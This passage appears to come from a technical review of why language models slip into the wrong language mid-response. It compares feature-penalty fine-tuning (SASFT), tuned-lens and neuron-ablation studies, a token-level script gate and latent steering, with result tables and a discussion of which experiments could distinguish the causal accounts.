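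Subtracting a feature at the final layer takes a large $\lambda$, probably because earlier layers carry Chinese features too, and large edits can damage a model's other abilities. Deng and colleagues therefore added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For an unwanted language $L$, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}} = \mathbb{E}_{j \neq L}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_j} \left[\sum_{s \in S_L} \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(f_s(x) - \alpha_{s,j}\bigr)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reduce}}$$

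Here $\mathcal{D}_j$ is the set of states from training text in language $j$, $S_L$ is the set of features specific to $L$, $f_s(x)$ is the pre-activation of feature $s$ in state $x$, and $\alpha_{s,j}$ is its average on text in language $j$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so only pre-activations above that average are penalized. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual penalty for predicting the wrong token, and $w$ sets the balance between this penalty and the one on pre-activations.

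If a Chinese feature averages −3 on Thai text and that average is the threshold, a value of −1 on a Thai state gets a penalty of 2. With a threshold of zero, there would be no penalty, although the feature is well above its usual level. In one setting, Gemma 2 2B slipped into Russian in 0.57% of responses after ordinary fine-tuning, 0.90% with a threshold of zero, and 0.22% with the average-based threshold.

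For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 50,000 English examples, 50,000 in Chinese, Russian or Korean, and about 1,000 in each of eleven other languages. They then gave it prompts in three languages that should not lead to the heavily trained one, such as Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese in the case of Chinese. The table gives the share of responses with a slip after ordinary fine-tuning and after SASFT:

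| Model | Into Chinese | Into Russian | Into Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.68% → 0.32% | 0.42% → 0.16% | 1.06% → 0.34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.80% → 0.34% | 0.05% → 0.01% | 0.50% → 0.24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48% → 0.32% | 0.79% → 0.22% | 0.37% → 0.20% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.68% → 0.31% | 0.19% → 0.03% | 0.23% → 0.02% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83% → 0.62% | 0.17% → 0.07% | 0.25% → 0.05% |

A second round on about twice as much data brings the total to 30 comparisons. SASFT cut the slips by more than half in 23 of them, and in one case removed them completely. Among the weakest results, slips into Chinese in Qwen3 8B fell by only 26% and 31%.

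One alternative to SASFT penalised the model directly for giving probability to tokens of the unwanted language, without using features. It reduced slips less than SASFT in all 30 cases. This bears on the cause of the slips because it suggests that working on the internal features does more than lower the final probabilities, although a differently tuned penalty might have narrowed the gap.

The other alternative was to raise the features of the right language instead of lowering those of the wrong one. If slips came simply from weak control, this should work about as well. In tests with Arabic and Thai prompts on two small models, it reduced the slip rate in 7 of 12 cases and increased it in two, while lowering the wrong language's features gave the best result or tied for it in all 12. That favours the surge account, but the numbers are tiny. For Arabic prompts in Gemma 2 2B, raising the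 Arabic features increased slips into Chinese from 1.14% to 1.31%, while lowering the Chinese features reduced them to 0.61%. If each of the 1,146 Arabic prompts ran once, those rates correspond to 13, 15 and 7 responses.

SASFT mostly left other abilities intact, with some exceptions. For example, when Qwen3 8B was trained on the Korean data, its translation score was 22.9 after ordinary fine-tuning but 19.0 after SASFT.

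*Qwen-Scope*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in May 2026 with autoencoders for seven Qwen models, repeats this analysis and adds a case study. A Qwen3 model had mixed Chinese into its answer to an English prompt. The researchers ranked features by their activity on that answer, found a Chinese feature near the top and suppressed it, and the model then answered only in English. This method is useful for debugging, but it has the same weakness as the final-layer test as evidence of a cause, because an answer that already contains Chinese text will activate Chinese features. The fine-tuning results in *Qwen-Scope* are the SASFT paper's figures for the two Qwen3 models, so they are not a replication.

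SASFT's success is good evidence that keeping these features down prevents many slips, but it doesn't explain why the features rise. The training data may be part of the answer, since slips into Korean were more common in all five models after ordinary fine-tuning on the larger Korean set than on the smaller one. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was 3.45% with the larger set and 1.06% with the smaller. The larger set was less balanced because it doubled the Korean and English examples but kept about 1,000 for each of the other languages. A model that has recently seen a hundred times as much Korean as Thai may have raised Korean features everywhere, without a particular event triggering each slip.

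### Conversion in the last layers

*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) examined a much larger failure. The study tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which was trained mainly on English, using prompts from Marchisio and colleagues' benchmark in which the user writes in the language they want the response to be in. Across 15 languages, only 36.5% of the responses had every line in the right language, compared with 96.8% for a version of the same model with multilingual instruction tuning.

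Across all responses, 39.9% of lines were in the right language, hardly more than the share of responses that were fully correct. If the responses were of similar length, only about 5% of the lines in a failed response were in the right language, so the typical failure was a reply almost entirely in English rather than one with a few stray English words.

Nie and colleagues located the confusion point in each failed response, the first token in the wrong language. They replaced it with the token the multilingual version produced for the same prompt, then let the original model continue. Line accuracy rose from 39.9% to 73.3%. The gain was largest in Russian, from 28.2% to 83.1%, and much smaller in Turkish, from 37.5% to 55.5%. So Llama 3 could often write the language well enough once it had the right token to follow. The test shows that a single wrong token can determine the rest of a reply,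 but it doesn't explain why the model produces that token.

Nie and colleagues read each layer with the tuned lens at the position just before the confusion point, and counted English and target-language words among the ten most likely. They did the same for correct responses, in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish and Chinese. English words were more common in the early and middle layers in both groups. In correct responses, the number of target-language words then rose steeply and overtook the number of English words in the last few layers. In failed responses, it did not, and English words remained more common. The researchers conclude that the model fails to convert a shared, English-leaning concept into the target language.

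Part of this pattern follows from the method. The researchers sorted the responses by whether the model went on to write English, and the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so its reading of the last layers must show English in one group and the target language in the other. Only the similarity of the two groups before then is informative. It does not locate the fault in the last layers, because patching shows that a state can carry the target language for many layers before the lens detects it. A weak language signal in the middle of the network could look normal through the lens and take effect only at the end.

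### Removing a hundred neurons

Next the researchers looked for the neurons responsible. They scored each MLP neuron by how much it raised the probability of the wrong-language token $w$:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(v) = \log p(w \mid h + A + v) - \log p(w \mid h + A)$$

Here $h$ is the state entering the layer, $A$ is what attention adds to it, and $v$ is what the neuron adds. A neuron that raises the probability of an English word from 20% to 30% scores $\log 1.5$, or about 0.41. The highest-scoring neurons were concentrated in the last layers, but the formula is biased towards those layers because it applies the final word-prediction step directly to each layer. An early neuron that works by activating later ones would get a low score.

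Nie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons and set the chosen ones to zero while the model wrote. The figures are the percentage of lines in the right language, and the average covers 14 languages without English:

| Neurons removed | Average | Chinese | Russian | Japanese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.7 | 24.0 | 28.2 | 17.4 | 23.5 |
| most often among the top 300 | 35.8 | 22.1 | 27.7 | 19.3 | 23.1 |
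| highest total score | 67.1 | 80.6 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 33.3 |
| largest drop in score after multilingual tuning | 77.8 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 50.0 | 40.3 |

Removing the neurons that turned up most often made no difference. The best results came from removing the neurons whose scores fell most after multilingual tuning. This recovered much of what tuning achieves, though the average was still well below the tuned model's 98% and the gains in Korean were modest. The method also needs a tuned model to find the neurons, so it is more useful for studying the failure than for avoiding tuning.

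The effect also appeared with prompts from a different source. General abilities stayed about the same on average. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, average accuracy fell from 46.4% to 44.9%, but some languages changed more. Accuracy rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish, and fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, which is no better than guessing among three answers.

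The repair does not match the explanation very well. If conversion fails because the components that produce Russian words stay inactive, the obvious repair is to activate them. Nie and colleagues instead removed neurons that favour English words, which would make more sense if a surge in English features caused the errors. Their result shows that late neurons push Llama 3 towards English strongly enough to affect its output, but not whether these neurons were unusually active before the errors or had their normal activity and were not sufficiently counteracted.

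*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) tests failed conversion more directly. It identifies neurons that move internal states towards the region of the output language, and turns off the top 1,000. Llama 3 8B then produced gibberish for many prompts, but it sometimes gave a coherent, relevant answer in another language, such as English. Some answers also mixed the input language with another one. A failure of conversion can therefore produce both kinds of error without anyone strengthening the meaning or the unwanted language. It may not explain errors in ordinary use, however, because those seldom come with gibberish.

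### The choice of the next token

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last step, in which the model scores its vocabulary and picks a token. In Qwen3 8B, they found that a token in the right language is almost always among the three highest-scoring at a confusion point, and that Chinese and Latin-script tokens have an advantage because many of their rows in the unembedding matrix are unusually long. On this account, the model can have a good internal state and still write the wrong script.

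Random sampling is not the main cause of mixed-language output. Always choosing the most probable token reduced the share of Qwen3 8B's responses with stray Chinese or Japanese characters only from 4.5% to 4.2%. At confusion points where the wrong-language token was not the most probable, random sampling would often have selected another token anyway.

Their repair, the Language Confusion Gate, is the small network that blocks unsuitable scripts. It has two layers, reads the model's final state and distinguishes four groups of tokens: Chinese and Japanese, Latin script, symbols, and everything else. The researchers trained it on the model's own candidates, with no human labels. They divided every score by the length of the token's row, kept the top candidates, and marked a group as acceptable if at least one of its tokens was among them:

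$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S_{\text{adjusted}} \cap \mathcal{F}_i \neq \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_{\text{adjusted}}$ is the set of top candidates after the division, and $\mathcal{F}_i$ is the set of tokens in group $i$. The training text covered more than 200 languages.

Suppose a model is writing Korean and assigns 50% probability to a Chinese token, 45% to a Korean one and 5% to an English one. If the gate accepts only the group that contains Korean, it blocks the other two tokens and the model writes the Korean one. The gate does nothing if all the likely candidates belong to accepted groups. It also does nothing if none of them do, on the assumption that the model's prediction is then more reliable than the gate's. It never blocks symbols or the group for other scripts, and it always allows the script of the previous word.

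The table sets the results on translation next to the row lengths:

| Model | Chinese and Japanese tokens with very long rows | Responses with stray Chinese or Japanese | Latin-script tokens with very long rows | Responses with stray Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 10.7% | 4.5% → 0.1% | 4.6% | 12.1% → 2.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 6.5% | 1.0% → 0.0% | 5.5% | 4.4% → 0.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.4% | 3.0% → 0.4% | 6.0% | 8.4% → 2.9% |
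| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9% | 0.2% → 0.1% | 5.0% | 1.0% → 0.5% |

"Very long" means among the longest 5% in the vocabulary. For Chinese and Japanese, models with more long rows tend to make more errors, though Llama has more of them than the larger Qwen model. Latin script shows no such relation. Its share of long rows is nearly the same in all four models, while the error rates range from 1.0% to 12.1%, so row length can't explain much of that difference.

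For a better test of row length, the researchers trained a second gate on candidates without the division by length. It reduced stray Latin letters in Qwen3 8B from 12.1% to 6.2%, while the standard gate reduced them to 2.0%. Correcting for length therefore gives a better indication of which script belongs in the text. This supports row length as one contributor. It also suggests that the final state usually still carries the right language when the model picks the wrong token, which fits poorly with any account in which the model has lost that information altogether.

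The gate's success is also weak evidence for any particular cause of a slip. The gate would work equally well if Chinese features had become much more active or the meaning had grown too strong, as long as an acceptable token remained among the candidates.

### Sparing legitimate mixing

A repair that blocked every foreign word would prevent a model from writing "Python" in a Korean sentence. Zhang and colleagues therefore separated translations by whether their human-made reference contains Latin letters. Among translations whose reference does, the gate allowed the English in 86.7% of the cases where human judges found Qwen3 8B's use of it natural.

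It still made the models use less English. The share of Qwen3 8B's translations in this group that contained Latin letters fell from 46.3% to 25.9%, compared with 38.4% for the human references and 23.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the lost English was probably unnecessary, but the fall to well below the human references suggests that some of it was needed. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely changed, whereas training Qwen3 8B to prefer answers in a single language lowered it from 61.4% to 57.3%.

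SASFT handles legitimate mixing differently, penalizing a Chinese feature only when its value exceeds the feature's average for the language of the text. That average includes any normal mixing in the training text. But the evaluation uses prompts chosen so that the responses should contain no Chinese, and it counts every Chinese character as an error, so it cannot measure how much useful mixing survives.

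### Steering along a language axis

*Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* offers a repair that needs no theory of the cause. Goncharov, Kondusov and Zaytsev used principal component analysis (PCA) of translated sentences to find the direction $v$ that their language classifier relied on. They then changed each state in the last two layers according to

$$\tilde{h} = h + s\,\bigl((h - \bar{h}) \cdot v\bigr)\,v$$

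where $\bar{h}$ is the average state and $s$ is the strength. If $p$ is a state's position along the axis, the edit moves it to $(1+s)p$. A strength of −1 would put every state in the middle, but the best values were mostly between −2 and −5, so the edit carried states well over to the opposite side.

The test texts began in English and switched to another language halfway through a 20-word passage. The test compared the model's next-word probabilities for these texts with those for the all-English versions. For Chinese in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, steering reduced the divergence from 10.15 to 4.52. In longer continuations by Llama 3.2 1B, steering reduced an index of language mixing from 0.64 to 0.03 for Chinese and from 0.62 to 0.11 for Spanish. The index was 0.02 after an all-English text.

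Small changes in strength could turn a fluent answer into endless repetition. One reason may be that the formula, as written, pushes a state already on the English side towards the other language whenever $s$ is below −1. For Hindi in Qwen, the best strength was +5, which is the wrong sign for this method, so the axis there probably reflects something other than language.

Steering is easier to set up than the gate but harder to control, because it alters every state, whereas the gate is applied separately at each token and usually does nothing. The steering test is also less like a real slip, because a model that continues in Chinese after ten words of Chinese has made no mistake. The experiment therefore shows that steering can override a strong cue in the text, but not that it removes the cause of an unprompted switch.

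### What would tell the accounts apart

The accounts make different predictions about the moments before a slip, if we compare them with similar moments when the model stayed in the right language:

| Account | What should differ before a slip | Change that should prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | shared meaning features rise first, and language control then has less effect | weaken the meaning slightly |
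| Surge | the unwanted language's features rise, with no earlier change in the meaning | lower those features where they first rise |
| Failed conversion | nothing until the late layers, where features for the wanted language stay low | activate the late components for the wanted language |
| Token choice | little or nothing in the state | correct the scores or block the script |

Deng and colleagues measured the unwanted language's features before slips, and Nie and colleagues measured how likely words of each language were. Neither group tracked shared meaning features, so their results can't show whether those features rose first. A rise in a Chinese feature is also consistent with explanations other than the surge account. If a concept is linked more strongly to Chinese words, activating it more strongly could also activate Chinese features, as the competition account allows. If Thai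 features normally suppress Chinese ones, a failure of the Thai features would let the Chinese ones rise. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to have similar links, in which features for one language suppress words of another.

The high rate of slips into Chinese after Thai and Arabic prompts is equally ambiguous. Row length could explain it, because tokens in those scripts rarely have long rows, but so could weak language control, because most models have seen less Thai and Arabic than French.

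Unlucky sampling can't be the main cause of mixed-language output in Qwen3 8B. SASFT works better than a plain penalty on tokens, which suggests that something in the model's internal state matters as well as the last step. These experiments don't count against the competition account, mainly because they did not test its distinctive claim.

The accounts could also describe successive stages of one failure, in which a strong meaning signal raises Chinese features and these outweigh the Thai ones in the last layers. An experiment could test this by intervening at each stage. Weakening the meaning features just before a slip should lower the Chinese features in later layers if the meaning signal is what raises them, and leave them high if something else does. Timing alone would not show the cause, because a question about a Chinese poet could raise both kinds of feature without either causing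 the other.

*Latent Mechanisms of Code-Switching in Large Language Models* compares three methods, each of which could find features that change the output language. Editing such features might stop a slip into another language even if the slip began somewhere else, so a successful edit would not show where it began.

The studies also differ in what they count as an error. Nie and colleagues mostly explain why an English-centred model answers in English, which may have more to do with how it starts a reply than with losing control of the language halfway through. SASFT and the gate deal with stray characters from another script. None of the three would catch a single English word in a French sentence, although a bias towards English words most clearly predicts this kind of error.
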